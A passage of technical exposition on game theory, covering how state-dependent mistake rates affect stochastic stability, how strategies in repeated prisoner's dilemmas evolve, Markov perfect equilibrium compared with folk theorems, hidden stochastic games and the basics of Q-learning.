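The lowest-resistance tree for joint ownership goes from one kind of sole ownership to the other and then to joint ownership, with resistance 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12. The lowest-resistance tree for either kind of sole ownership has resistance 3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24. Since 5/12 is smaller, joint ownership is the stochastically stable norm. A norm that leaves one side with very little is easier to upset, because a few departures can make that side want a change.

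### Error rates that depend on the state

Bergin and Lipman object that such predictions depend on how the error rate varies from state to state. If mutations are experiments, people getting 8 have less reason to experiment than people getting 6. Let the error rate in the ten-person group be ε² when fewer than four people choose B and ε otherwise. The probability of leaving A is now of order (ε²)⁴ = ε⁸, while the probability of leaving B is of order ε⁷. This reverses the prediction, and at ε = 0.01 the group spends about 98% of its time at A.

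Their much more general theorem applies to any stationary distribution of the error-free chain. Under mild conditions on how mistakes affect play, one can choose a small error rate for each state so that the chain with mistakes has a stationary distribution arbitrarily close to the original one. Small mistakes can therefore support any long-run prediction that was possible without them, unless the analyst restricts how the error rates vary across states.

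Mistake rates that vary by state can change which classes are stochastically stable only if the rates shrink at different speeds. If the rate in each state is a fixed multiple of a common ε, the same classes remain stochastically stable, though their shares of long-run play can change when there are several. For example, if tit-for-tat players err half as often after mutual cooperation as after other outcomes, the shares of cooperation, alternation and defection become 40%, 40% and 20%, and the average payoff rises from 2.25 to 2.4. If they instead err with probability ε² after mutual cooperation and ε otherwise, cooperation's share tends to 100% and the average payoff tends to 3 as ε goes to 0.

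van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, reply with a model in which people can make mistakes rarer by taking more care, but care is costly. They choose the error rate ε at which a little more care would cost as much as it saves. For one cost function in the paper, this gives

ε = δ/(δ + l),

where l is the payoff that a mistake loses and δ is the weight on the cost of care. As δ shrinks, a mistake that loses twice as much becomes half as likely, but both probabilities fall at the same speed. In the coordination game, a mistake loses 4 when everyone chooses A and 6 when everyone chooses B. Mistakes are therefore rarer at B, which was already harder to leave, and the original prediction survives. van Damme and Weibull prove that the earlier selection results hold more generally under regularity conditions on the cost of care. They also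 give an example that violates the conditions, in which there need not be a unique stochastically stable equilibrium.

Bergin and Lipman assume that players experiment more or less often depending on how well they are doing, and payoffs are higher in A. Van Damme and Weibull assume that players make mistakes more or less often depending on how much they would lose, and mistakes lose more in B. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that van Damme and Weibull's result comes from this dependence on losses, not from the cost of care itself. Which assumption is better depends on whether departures from best replies are deliberate trials or slips, and that cannot be settled mathematically.

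In repeated games, a mistake affects payoffs in later rounds as well as the current one. At ε = 0.01, a mistake that ends mutual cooperation between tit-for-tat players lowers each player's total future payoff by about 37 units on average, while a mistake that ends mutual defection raises it by about 63. If people take more care to avoid more harmful mistakes, tit-for-tat players should cooperate more than the uniform error rate implies.

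### Mistakes and the evolution of strategies

Evolutionary models describe which strategies spread through a population when successful ones reproduce or attract imitators. If players never make mistakes, unconditional cooperators can become common by chance in a population of tit-for-tat players, because everyone always cooperates and the two strategies earn the same. Defectors can then exploit the unconditional cooperators.

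Mistakes can break a tie between two strategies that otherwise play identically, because they create situations where the strategies act differently. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) proves that, if mistakes are always possible, a deterministic strategy can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare newcomers cannot displace it. This holds for any strategy that is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of actions. Unconditional defection and a modified version of tit-for-tat both meet this condition, so mistakes make stability possible but do not ensure cooperation.

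*A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) drew attention to win-stay lose-shift through simulations. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) later analysed the competition between strategies mathematically. In its model, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. At each step, one member of the population reproduces, with a probability proportional to a constant plus the member's average payoff in an infinitely repeated game with rare mistakes. The offspring replaces a randomly chosen member and occasionally switches to a different strategy. When these switches are very rare, the whole population almost always uses one strategy, so each strategy's long-run share is approximately the fraction of time for which the whole population uses it.

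The winner depends on which strategies compete. With only unconditional defection and tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat prevails in large populations. Adding unconditional cooperation hands the population to the defectors. With win-stay lose-shift as a fourth strategy, the results for 10,000 individuals, a cost of 1 and a constant of 10 are as follows:

| Benefit b | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift |
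|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05% | 97.4% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 92.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 2.5 | 0.01% | 3.4% | 0.06% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In very large populations the switch occurs at b/c = 2. A defector facing win-stay lose-shift receives the benefit every other round and so earns b/2 per round on average, while two win-stay lose-shift players earn b − c each. b − c is larger than b/2 exactly when b is more than 2c. Without tit-for-tat, the threshold is at least 3, because win-stay lose-shift must then displace the defectors directly. Tit-for-tat never prevails for long in the four-strategy contest, but it invades defectors easily and so opens the way for win-stay lose-shift.

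With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector who alternates between 5 and 1 averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, so these payoffs lie exactly on the corresponding boundary. This is why mistakes were enough to tip the earlier comparison towards defection, by 2.985 to 2.951. Win-stay lose-shift's success in evolutionary models may not hold for these payoffs and needs checking.

Imhof and colleagues also added generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection. When it forgives one defection in ten, it prevails 67% of the time at b = 2, but win-stay lose-shift still prevails 94% of the time at b = 2.5. Baek and colleagues compared whole classes of strategies instead of a few selected ones. When cooperating means giving up little payoff, allowing randomisation helps cooperation among reactive strategies because it makes generous tit-for-tat possible, but it does not help among memory-one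 strategies, where the deterministic win-stay lose-shift already works best. When cooperating means giving up a lot of payoff, randomisation can help memory-one players too. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) proposes principles for choosing the competing strategies, including that the set should be unbiased and its members computationally equivalent.

The timing of moves also matters. If players take turns, a win-stay lose-shift player cooperates when the last two moves, one by each player, were the same. After one mistaken defection, the moves run D, D, C, D, D, C and so on. A mistake during full cooperation always ends it, but only one in three mistakes during this cycle restores it, so play is fully cooperative a quarter of the time. Since a third of the moves in the cycle are cooperative, the overall cooperation rate is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, no better than tit-for-tat's.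 Simulated matches in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* fit this calculation, with pairs of win-stay lose-shift players earning 106.5 per match and tit-for-tat pairs 104.5, compared with 190 for unconditional cooperators. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that when memory-one players take turns and make errors, stable cooperation requires randomisation, and none of the strategies involved is evolutionarily stable.

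*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that the size of the error rate matters too. Any error removes the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation among the four deterministic reactive strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and its opposite. None of these both recovers from mistakes and resists defectors. Deterministic memory-one strategies, which include win-stay lose-shift, keep the advantage at low error rates and lose it at higher ones.

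*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) studies memory-one strategies whose cooperation probabilities all lie between ε and 1−ε. Evolution usually leads to the highest joint payoff, but in some games it stops doing so once ε reaches about 0.01. The results barely change if each match has a 0.001 chance of ending after every round, for an average of 1,000 rounds. At an error rate of 0.01, the two players make about 20 mistakes in a match of that length, enough to reveal how most pairs of strategies recover.

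## Strategies that punish: what stationary analysis leaves out

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a stochastic game with a single state, so a stationary strategy is a fixed probability of cooperating. Against an opponent who plays such a strategy, nothing a player does now affects what the opponent does later, and defecting earns more in every round. The only stationary equilibrium is therefore permanent defection, which gives each player a payoff of 1 per round.

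Players who react to the past can do much better. Under grim trigger, a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. Defecting against grim trigger earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

(1−β) × 5 + β × 1 = 5 − 4β.

Continuing to cooperate is worth 3, so a player gains nothing by defecting once β is at least 1/2. The threat to defect permanently is also credible, because permanent defection is itself an equilibrium.

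A temporary punishment can also deter defection. Suppose a defection sets off k rounds of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again. The defector gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next k rounds, so defecting brings no net gain if β + β² + … + βᵏ is at least 1.

| Rounds of punishment | Smallest β that deters defection |
|---|---|
| 1 | None below 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.544 |
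| Unlimited | 0.5 |

Win-stay lose-shift narrowly fails to deter defection at these payoffs because it punishes for only one round. Shorter punishments need more patient players to deter defection, but mistakes reduce payoffs less. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, two players who punish for two rounds average a payoff of about 2.915, while two who punish forever end up with about 1.030. The memory-one version of grim trigger yields slightly more, 1.040, because two simultaneous mistakes restart cooperation.

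### Which states are allowed

An analyst can still study these strategies as Markov chains, since grim trigger is stationary if the state includes a label, "cooperating" or "punishing". The stationary analysis excluded cooperation because it left that label out of the state.

Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, give a principled reason for leaving it out. They derive the state from the payoffs instead of letting the analyst choose it. They sort all histories into groups, and call a grouping consistent if, whenever the other players' strategies depend only on the group, each player ranks plans for the rest of the game the same way after every history in that group. The payoff-relevant state comes from the coarsest consistent grouping, the one that makes the fewest distinctions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this grouping puts all histories of the same length together,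 because a player whose opponent ignores the past has no reason to attend to it. A player attends to the label "punishing" only because the other player does, which Maskin and Tirole call "bootstrapping".

Some retaliation passes this test. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2012), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games*, describe a dilemma in which the players move alternately and each action stays in force until that player's next turn. Two of its actions are to cooperate and to defect. Each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 20 and the other player gets −20. The opponent's last action still affects payoffs, so it belongs in the state. For β between 1/2 and 2/3, repeating the opponent's last action is a Markov perfect equilibrium when play starts with cooperation. A player who defects gets 20 once and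 then 0 forever, which is no better than a steady 10 if β is at least 1/2. If β were above 2/3, a player facing defection would rather accept −20 for one round to restore cooperation.

The restriction also excludes arrangements without punishment. At β = 0.9, every stationary equilibrium of the shared-stock game gives at least one user exactly 2.5 from a Good stock. If a user sometimes takes a light catch in Good, doing so must be a best action there, and always doing so keeps the stock Good and yields 2.5. If both users always took heavy catches in Good, each would get less than 2.5, so each would prefer light ones.

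Now suppose the users take turns at the heavy catch when the stock is Good, and both take heavy catches when it is Bad. A Good stock then stays Good, and the user whose turn comes first gets 3.03 while the other gets 2.97. A user who takes a heavy catch out of turn gets only 2.87, because the stock may decline. Turn-taking is therefore an equilibrium, but not a Markov perfect one, because it depends on whose turn it is, which does not directly affect payoffs.

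### Folk theorems for stochastic games

Folk theorems describe the payoffs that history-dependent strategies can achieve in repeated games. A list of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if some joint behaviour produces it, including behaviour that alternates between outcomes. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player makes the best reply. No equilibrium gives a player less than this. The folk theorems show that, under suitable conditions, sufficiently patient players can get approximately any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs in equilibrium.

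In *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, Dutta (1995) extended the result to games with several states in which players observe one another's actions. Renault and Ziliotto (2018) list his conditions in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*. The long-run feasible payoffs and long-run minmax payoffs must not depend on the starting state, and the feasible payoffs must have full dimension, which with two players means that they fill an area instead of lying on a line.

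The stock game meets these conditions. Each user can secure a long-run average of 2.5 by taking light catches in Good, and the other can prevent anything higher by always taking heavy catches. Their combined payoff is at most 6 per round, which they reach by keeping the stock Good while one of them takes a heavy catch. Patient users can therefore achieve approximately any pair of payoffs in which each gets at least 2.5 and the total is at most 6. Taking turns with the heavy catch gives (3, 3), which reaches the maximum total.

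Two later papers allow for players who see only the state and a public signal, not one another's actions. The signal might be a market price that depends on every firm's output and on chance. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, require that no single player can prevent play from reaching any state. The stock game fails this requirement, because one user can keep a Good stock Good for ever. Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, require only that the set of equilibrium payoffs stops depending on the starting state as β rises to 1. This holds if play can reach some particular state from every other, whatever stationary strategies the players use. In the stock game, Good is such a state.

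The results in both papers also require public information that statistically reveals deviations and shows who deviated. In Hörner and colleagues' version, the state can supply this information. In one of their examples, player 1 is active in state 1 and player 2 is active in state 2. The active player chooses whether to grant a favour. Refusing gives both players 1, while granting gives the active player 0 and the other player 3. The other player doesn't see the choice, but the active player remains active in the next round with probability 0.1 after refusing and 0.9 after granting.

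With stationary strategies, both players always refuse, since refusing gives a higher immediate payoff and usually passes the turn to the other player, so each gets 1. Very patient players can get close to 1.5 each by granting favours, because the length of a turn is evidence of what the active player did. Turns last ten rounds on average if the active player always grants favours and about 1.1 rounds if the player always refuses. If the active player were equally likely to remain active after granting or refusing, the length of a turn would not be evidence of what the player did, and the only equilibrium payoffs would be (1, 1).

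### Why the starting state must not matter

Players can promise to punish or reward each other in later rounds, but an irreversible move can make those promises impossible to keep. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-round game can be the first round of a stochastic game whose second state is absorbing. If two players play the prisoner's dilemma once and then get 0 forever, neither can punish the other for defecting, so both defect however patient they are.

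When play can keep moving between states, the current state matters less to more patient players. As the economists Peski and Wiseman describe it, the discounted time until the state changes shrinks to zero as β approaches 1. A player may still gain by moving play to a favourable state, but the gain is temporary, and the other players can outweigh it with later punishments.

Absorbing states can even prevent the set of equilibrium payoffs from converging as β rises. Renault and Ziliotto construct a game in which player 1 first chooses whether to continue or move to an absorbing state with payoffs (1/2, 0) in every round. If player 1 continues, player 2 chooses whether to continue or move to an absorbing state with payoffs (0, 1/2). Each decision to continue gives both players 1/2 in that round. If both continue, they reach a last state where player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 0 in each round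 until at least one of them changes action. If both change in the same round, the payoffs are 0 and 1 forever after. If only one changes, both get −1 forever.

Each player will continue only if the last state is worth at least 1/2 to them. The two payoffs never add up to more than 1, so each must get exactly 1/2. If they change actions after N rounds, player 1 gets 1 − βᴺ, so βᴺ must equal 1/2. This is possible at β = 0.5, 0.707, 0.794 and so on, and at those values player 2 can get anything from 0 to 1/2 in equilibrium. At every β in between, the only equilibrium payoffs are (1/2, 0). The set of equilibrium payoffs therefore keeps switching as β approaches 1 and has no limit. Renault and Ziliotto prove that the set of stationary equilibrium payoffs, however, always converges in finite games.

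### Building punishments when actions move the state

Fudenberg and Yamamoto explain that treating each state as a separate repeated game works if actions do not affect the transitions but can fail if they do. Under this approach, a deviation in Good is punished only when the stock is next Good. In their example, a single player in state 1 can take 1 now and move to state 2, where the payoff is 0, or take 0 now and move to state 3, where the payoff is 3. Both states then lead back to state 1. A player who considers only state 1 takes the 1, but taking the 0 is better whenever β exceeds 1/3.

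For games in which players see one another's actions, Dutta adapted a method that Fudenberg and Maskin developed for repeated games in 1986. When a player deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff for long enough to cancel the gain. In a stochastic game the punishment strategy has to depend on the state, since the best way to punish someone in Good may be wrong in Bad. Punishing may lower the punishers' own payoffs, so play then moves to a path that rewards them but not the deviator. Full dimension makes it possible to adjust one player's payoff separately.

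When players see only signals, Fudenberg and Yamamoto divide play into stretches that end each time the state returns to its starting value. Within a stretch, the players follow strategies that depend only on the current state. At the end, they choose how to continue based on the signals they saw, and a player gets a lower future payoff if the signals about them looked suspicious. No single player can prevent the state from returning, so a stretch always has a positive chance of ending within at most as many rounds as there are states. A one-round gain has weight 1−β, so payoff adjustments of about that size are enough to offset it. For patient players, these adjustments are small enough to keep the promised payoffs feasible. Hörner and colleagues instead use long blocks of fixed length.

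The states alone no longer form a Markov chain under such strategies. To get one, an analyst would have to add to the state the promised future payoffs and the signals seen so far in the current stretch, and the promised payoffs can take infinitely many values. Finite-memory strategies are enough for a folk theorem when there is one state, but Fudenberg and Yamamoto left open whether they are enough when there are several.

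### The case for Markov perfect equilibrium

The folk theorems make prediction difficult. In the stock game, they allow almost any pair of payoffs in the triangle, from an even split to one user getting all the gains. Maskin and Tirole defend Markov perfect equilibrium partly because it usually leaves fewer equilibria. It also isolates the effect of the state variables, and the resulting models have fewer parameters to estimate and are easy to simulate.

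Maskin and Tirole also argue that Markov strategies are sensible because they are the simplest strategies consistent with rationality. Players who use them act the same way in any two situations that offer the same choices and preferences from then on, whatever happened before. These strategies also fit the principle that "minor causes should have minor effects".

Ariel Rubinstein objected that the simplicity of stationary strategies requires players to hold strange beliefs. Suppose a bargainer plans always to demand 50% of a surplus but demands 60% for 17 rounds. If the strategy is stationary, the other side must still expect a demand of 50% in round 18. Maskin and Tirole reply that this example is really about uncertainty over the bargainer's preferences. In a model that includes this uncertainty, beliefs about those preferences become part of the state, and the other side can learn from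 the 17 demands. The reply works for learning about preferences, but not when players know each other's preferences and are uncertain only about which equilibrium they are playing.

Another objection is that the restriction depends on exact ties. Suppose an early defection changes all later payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by a millionth. Histories with and without the defection may then count as different states, and grim trigger becomes a Markov strategy. Maskin and Tirole reply that the principle about minor causes limits the analyst to equilibria close to the Markov perfect equilibria of the original game. They prove that such equilibria exist for almost all games with finitely many rounds and actions. The analyst still has to judge which differences are minor.

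### What private payoff shocks rule out

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, justify Markov equilibria without starting from a preference for simplicity. No model captures payoffs exactly, so they add a small random shock to the payoff from each action. The shocks are independent across players and rounds, and each player observes only their own. An equilibrium is purifiable if it is a limit of equilibria of such games as the shocks shrink to zero. They prove that every purifiable equilibrium is Markov if only one player moves at a time and at most one player can see events beyond some fixed distance in the past.

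In one example, a chain store faces a new potential entrant in every round. If the entrant stays out, both get 1. If the entrant comes in, the store can accommodate, which gives the entrant 2 and the store 0, or fight, which gives the entrant 0 and the store −c. Each entrant sees only what happened in the previous round.

In one equilibrium, the store would fight any entry with probability 1/2, which makes every entrant indifferent between entering and staying out. Entrants stay out unless the store accommodated in the previous round, in which case they enter with probability c/(β(1 + c)). This makes the store indifferent between fighting and accommodating. With c = 1 and β = 0.9, the probability is about 0.56. No entry ever occurs. However, entrants expect the same response from the store whatever happened in the previous round, and they behave differently after accommodation only because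 they are indifferent.

Small shocks break the indifference, so the store almost always has a single best action. The next entrant will see only the current round, so the store's best action doesn't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. The current entrant then faces the same prospects after every history and also has a single best action. Fighting now cannot deter anyone later, so the store accommodates and every entrant comes in.

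The general argument is similar. With shocks, a player lets an old event affect a choice only if that event will affect somebody's later behaviour. Bhaskar and colleagues' 2012 paper shows that if one player's strategy depends on events more than K rounds old, some other player's must depend on events more than K + 1 rounds old. Repeating the argument leads to unlimited memory, which the assumptions exclude.

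This also answers the objection that an analyst can make any equilibrium Markov by enlarging the state. Adding the previous outcome to the state makes the deterrence equilibrium in the chain-store game formally Markov, but shocks that do not depend on that outcome still eliminate it.

The result does not extend to simultaneous moves. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger needs only one round of memory, since a player can cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect after anything else. For β above 1/2, each player strictly prefers to follow this rule after every outcome, so sufficiently small shocks do not change either player's choices. Each player responds to the last outcome because the other does so at the same moment, and the equilibrium does not require a chain of ever longer memories.

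Even when only one player moves at a time, the result depends on what players see. In another of Bhaskar and colleagues' examples, each player in turn can pay 1 to give the previous player 2. If each sees only the total of the last two contributions, contributing only when that total is 2 can be an equilibrium that survives the shocks. A player who refuses lowers the next total to 1, so the next player refuses too. Players who see a total of 1 cannot tell which of the last two players failed to contribute, which helps to sustain the punishment.

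### Choosing between the two approaches

The case for Markov perfect equilibrium is strongest when players act in turn and are regularly replaced, or know little about the distant past. Bhaskar and colleagues apply their result to bargaining with alternating offers, to competing firms that set output in turn, and to a model in which each young generation can support the old. In the last model, the transfers can continue if the young support only those who gave when young, but this rule is no longer an equilibrium once the shocks are added. The only remaining equilibrium is the Markov one, in which the young give nothing.

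The result does not cover every model with alternating moves. If firms sell identical products and set prices in turn, a firm that charges more than its rival sells nothing, so a shock to its costs does not affect its current profit and cannot break ties. Even where the result applies, some cooperation can remain. Maskin and Tirole showed in 1988 that firms setting prices in turn can sustain collusive prices with Markov strategies, because a rival's current price directly affects profits.

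History-dependent strategies are the more natural assumption when a few long-lived players act simultaneously and watch one another, as when cartel members set prices at the same time or countries renew fishing quotas every year. The purification argument gives no reason to exclude punishment in these cases, and an analyst who excludes it can mistake the effect of that assumption for a fact about the industry or the fishery. In the stock game, an analyst who considered only stationary equilibria would conclude that one user must always be left with 2.5, although the users could get about 3 each by taking turns.

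## Changing rules, hidden states and learning players

Punishment and turn-taking follow fixed rules, so an analyst can handle them by adding a label to the state. This may not work if the rules of the game change over time, players cannot see the state, or the other players are still learning. In each case, the transition probabilities a player faces do not stay fixed.

### Rules that change over time

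If the rules vary with the round number, play under stationary strategies is a time-inhomogeneous Markov chain, with a separate transition matrix for each round. A starting distribution μ becomes μP₁P₂…P_t after t rounds. In a long record, this shows up as the same state and actions having different consequences early and late. In general no stationary distribution exists, because the next matrix may change a distribution that the current one leaves unchanged. The effect of the starting state may still fade, meaning that the distributions from any two starting states draw together even if both keep changing.

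Round t multiplies the difference between the state distributions from two starts by at most Dobrushin's coefficient δ(P_t), so the first t rounds multiply it by at most δ(P₁)δ(P₂)…δ(P_t). If this product tends to zero, the effect of the starting state dies out. In a fishery where a Good stock declines with probability 0.1 and the recovery probability drifts between 0.2 and 0.4, each coefficient is at most 0.7, so the difference shrinks by at least 30% each round.

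The harder cases are chains that change state less and less often. Suppose the stock changes state on entering round t with probability a_t, whether it is Good or Bad. The influence of the start, meaning the difference it makes to the probability of Good, is then exactly

(1 − 2a₂)(1 − 2a₃)…(1 − 2a_t).

If every a_t is below 1/2, this product tends to zero exactly when the a_t add up to infinity.

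If a_t = 1/t² from the second round on, the change probabilities add up to only 0.645. The product of the factors 1 − 2a_t tends to 0.217, so the probability that a stock that starts Good is Good in round t tends to 0.608. The expected number of changes is finite, so the stock eventually stops changing.

With a_t = 1/t, the sum grows without limit. The change into round 2 is a fair coin toss, so the starting state has no influence on later rounds. The influence of later states also fades with time. Engländer and Volkov (2016), in *Turning a coin over instead of tossing it*, show that the influence of the state in round i on the state in round j is i(i−1)/(j(j−1)). The influence of round 10 is therefore 0.009 on round 100 and 0.00009 on round 1,000.

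Even so, the average payoff does not settle. Engländer and Volkov prove that, after many rounds, the share of time spent in Good is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Between rounds 1,000 and 1,000,000, the stock changes state only about seven times on average, so the latest spell usually makes up a large part of all the rounds played so far.

| Chance of a change in round t | Does the chain forget its start? | Long-run share of rounds in Good |
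|---|---|---|
| Constant, between 0 and 1 | Yes | 1/2 |
| 1/√t | Yes | 1/2, approached slowly |
| 1/t | Yes | Never settles |
| 1/t² | No | 0 or 1 |

If the rules change in a repeating cycle, adding the point in the cycle to the state restores a time-homogeneous chain. Suppose there are two rounds a year, and a Bad stock recovers with probability 0.3 after a summer round and 0.1 after a winter one, while a Good stock always declines with probability 0.1. Adding the season gives four states, and in the long run the stock is Good in 65.4% of summers and 69.2% of winters. A single two-state matrix fitted to the whole record would give the correct overall share of Good rounds, 67.3%, but a recovery probability of about 0.21, twice the true winter figure.

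A trend such as warming water never repeats, so a seasonal clock does not help. If the matrices converge to a limit that has one recurrent class and is not periodic, the distribution converges to the limit's stationary distribution. In the 1/t example, the state never changes under the limiting matrix, so that matrix has two recurrent classes and the result does not apply.

Discounted zero-sum games remain solvable under any known schedule of changes. Shapley's equation then links the value in one round to the value in the next:

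v_t(s) = val over a, b of [(1−β) r_t(s, a, b) + β Σ q_t(s′ | s, a, b) v_{t+1}(s′)].

The optimal strategies generally depend on the round number. The analyst has to forecast the rules, but only for the rounds that carry significant weight. At β = 0.9, all the rounds after round 50 together carry about 0.5% of the total weight.

### States that players cannot see

Suppose two coin-tossing users cannot see the stock, but each round they receive a survey that reports its state correctly with probability 0.8. Before any survey, the probability that the stock is Good is its long-run value, 0.75. If the latest two surveys are both favourable, the probability is 0.96. If the latest is favourable but the one before it was unfavourable, the probability is 0.83. Older surveys therefore still help to predict the next one, so the latest survey alone is not a Markov state.

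The users' belief about the stock does form a Markov chain. If p is the current probability of Good, the probability before the next survey is g = 0.3 + 0.6p, and a favourable survey raises it to

0.8g / (0.8g + 0.2(1−g)).

The new belief depends only on the old one and the new survey. But beliefs can take infinitely many values, since each survey can change the current belief to either of two new ones.

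Renault and Ziliotto call a game of this kind a hidden stochastic game, and suggest it as a model of firms that extract a resource without knowing how much remains. Players see one another's actions and public signals, but not the state. Because the signals are public, the players share one belief about the hidden state, and the analysis can treat that belief as the state. With private signals, each player would also need beliefs about what the others believe.

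For discounted zero-sum payoffs, Shapley's equation still has exactly one solution, and both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the belief. Mertens and Neyman's theorem on the uniform value, which covers very long games, no longer applies because it requires finitely many states.

### Ziliotto's game

Jean-François Mertens conjectured in 1986 that every finite zero-sum repeated game has a limiting value as players become more patient, whatever they observe. Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, disproved this with a game of seven states and two actions per player.

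The game has two sides. On the paying side, player 2 pays player 1 one unit per round, and only player 2's actions matter. On the free side, nobody pays, and only player 1's actions matter. The player in control wants to leave, and in each round either waits or tries to leave. A successful attempt moves play to the other side, but a failed one keeps it on the current side forever.

An attempt made on arrival at either side is sure to fail, but waiting can reduce the risk. After each round of waiting, both players see a good or a bad signal with equal probability. A bad signal makes failure certain again. Each consecutive good signal halves player 1's risk, while player 2's risk falls to a quarter of its previous value after every second one. Player 1 can therefore choose a risk of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but player 2 can choose only 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on.

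Low risks take a long time to reach. Ten good signals in a row reduce either player's risk to 1/1,024, but take 2,046 rounds on average. In general, reaching a low risk r takes about 2/r rounds, which have a discounted weight of about 2(1−β)/r. A player therefore wants to minimise

r + 2(1−β)/r.

The best risk is √(2(1−β)). Taking twice or half that risk makes the total cost 25% higher.

If L₁ and L₂ are the two players' costs, the value from the paying side is approximately L₂/(L₁ + L₂), because L₂ measures the weight that play spends paying 1 and L₁ the weight it spends paying 0. When both players can choose the ideal risk, the value is close to 1/2. When the ideal risk is an odd power of 1/2, only player 1 can choose it, and the value is close to 2.5/(2 + 2.5) = 5/9. Exact calculation with Ziliotto's formula gives the following values:

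| 1−β | Ideal risk | Value from the paying side |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8,192 | 1/64 | 0.508 |
| 1/32,768 | 1/128 | 0.559 |
| 1/131,072 | 1/256 | 0.502 |
| 1/524,288 | 1/512 | 0.556 |

The value keeps swinging between two limits, so the game has no limiting value and no uniform value. In a larger version, the values of games with a fixed number of rounds also fail to converge. Ziliotto shows that the same effect can occur without hidden states, using a version in which players see the state but choose their risk from an infinite set. Its value swings between the same two limits.

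The problem can be even worse in games that are not zero-sum. Renault and Ziliotto construct a hidden game with 13 states and payoffs between 0 and 1. In one version, every equilibrium gives each player between 0.25 and 0.35 at some discount factors and between 0.65 and 0.75 at others, and both kinds of discount factor occur arbitrarily close to 1. Equilibrium payoffs therefore don't converge as the discount factor approaches 1, whichever equilibrium is chosen at each discount factor.

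### Which kinds of forgetting are enough

A long-run value does exist if beliefs are regularly reset. In *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*, Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026) require that there is a target belief for any strategies and any desired closeness. Whatever players believed at the start, their beliefs must come that close to the target with at least some fixed probability after a fixed number of rounds. They call this the Doeblin condition, after a similar condition for Markov chains.

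Under this condition, every zero-sum hidden game has a uniform value, which is the same for every initial belief. An algorithm can approximate this value to any accuracy, given the number of rounds a reset takes and the probability of a reset. The algorithm replaces the infinite set of beliefs with a finite grid and a record of recent play, and the resets keep rounding errors from accumulating. But no algorithm can decide, for every such game, whether the value exceeds a given number.

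Even with a single decision-maker, no algorithm can approximate the uniform value in general. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in 2003, and their result holds even when the decision-maker receives no signals. The value itself always exists in this setting, as Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved in 2002. Chatterjee and colleagues recount both results.

Two simpler conditions guarantee resets. The first applies to blind games, in which players see only the actions. It requires the product of the transition matrices to have a small Dobrushin coefficient for every sufficiently long sequence of actions. The transitions of the shared stock satisfy this condition. If the users never saw the stock, each round would shrink the difference between any two beliefs about it by at least 20%, whatever they caught.

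The other condition, primitivity, allows signals. It requires that every sufficiently long sequence of actions and signals could start in any state and end in any state.

A weaker condition, which Chatterjee and colleagues call weak ergodicity, is not enough. It requires two initial beliefs to converge after the same long history, but only if that history is possible under both. Ziliotto's game satisfies it because a player stuck on the free side never sees a history that reaches the paying side, so the condition does not apply across the two situations. The Doeblin condition rules out beliefs that can never be reset, such as the belief in this game that play is stuck.

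It is an open problem whether an algorithm can always determine if a hidden game satisfies the Doeblin condition. Algorithms exist for checking primitivity, and for checking ergodicity in blind games, but they may need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

### When the other players are learning

When several players learn at once, each faces a Markov decision process that changes as the others adapt, so the same action in the same state becomes more or less rewarding over time.

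Q-learning is a standard method of learning by trial and error. The learner keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the total discounted payoff from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After receiving a payoff r and reaching state s′, it replaces the old estimate with

(1−α) Q(s, a) + α [r + β max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, an old estimate of 20, a payoff of 3 and a best estimate of 30 in the next state give 18 + 0.1 × (3 + 27) = 21. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but explores by choosing at random with probability ε.

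A single learner's estimates converge to the true values if it never stops exploring and its learning rate falls at a suitable speed. For its behaviour to become optimal, exploration must also shrink, but not too fast. If the probability of exploring in round t is 1/t, the probabilities sum to infinity and the learner never stops exploring. If the probability falls exponentially, the sum is finite, so the learner eventually stops exploring and may never retry an action that once looked bad.

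The learning rates must also add up to infinity. If an estimate is updated at rates α₂, α₃, …, its initial value has a weight of (1−α₂)(1−α₃)…, a product like the one for the two-state chain. With rates of 1/t² from the second update, that weight never falls below one half.

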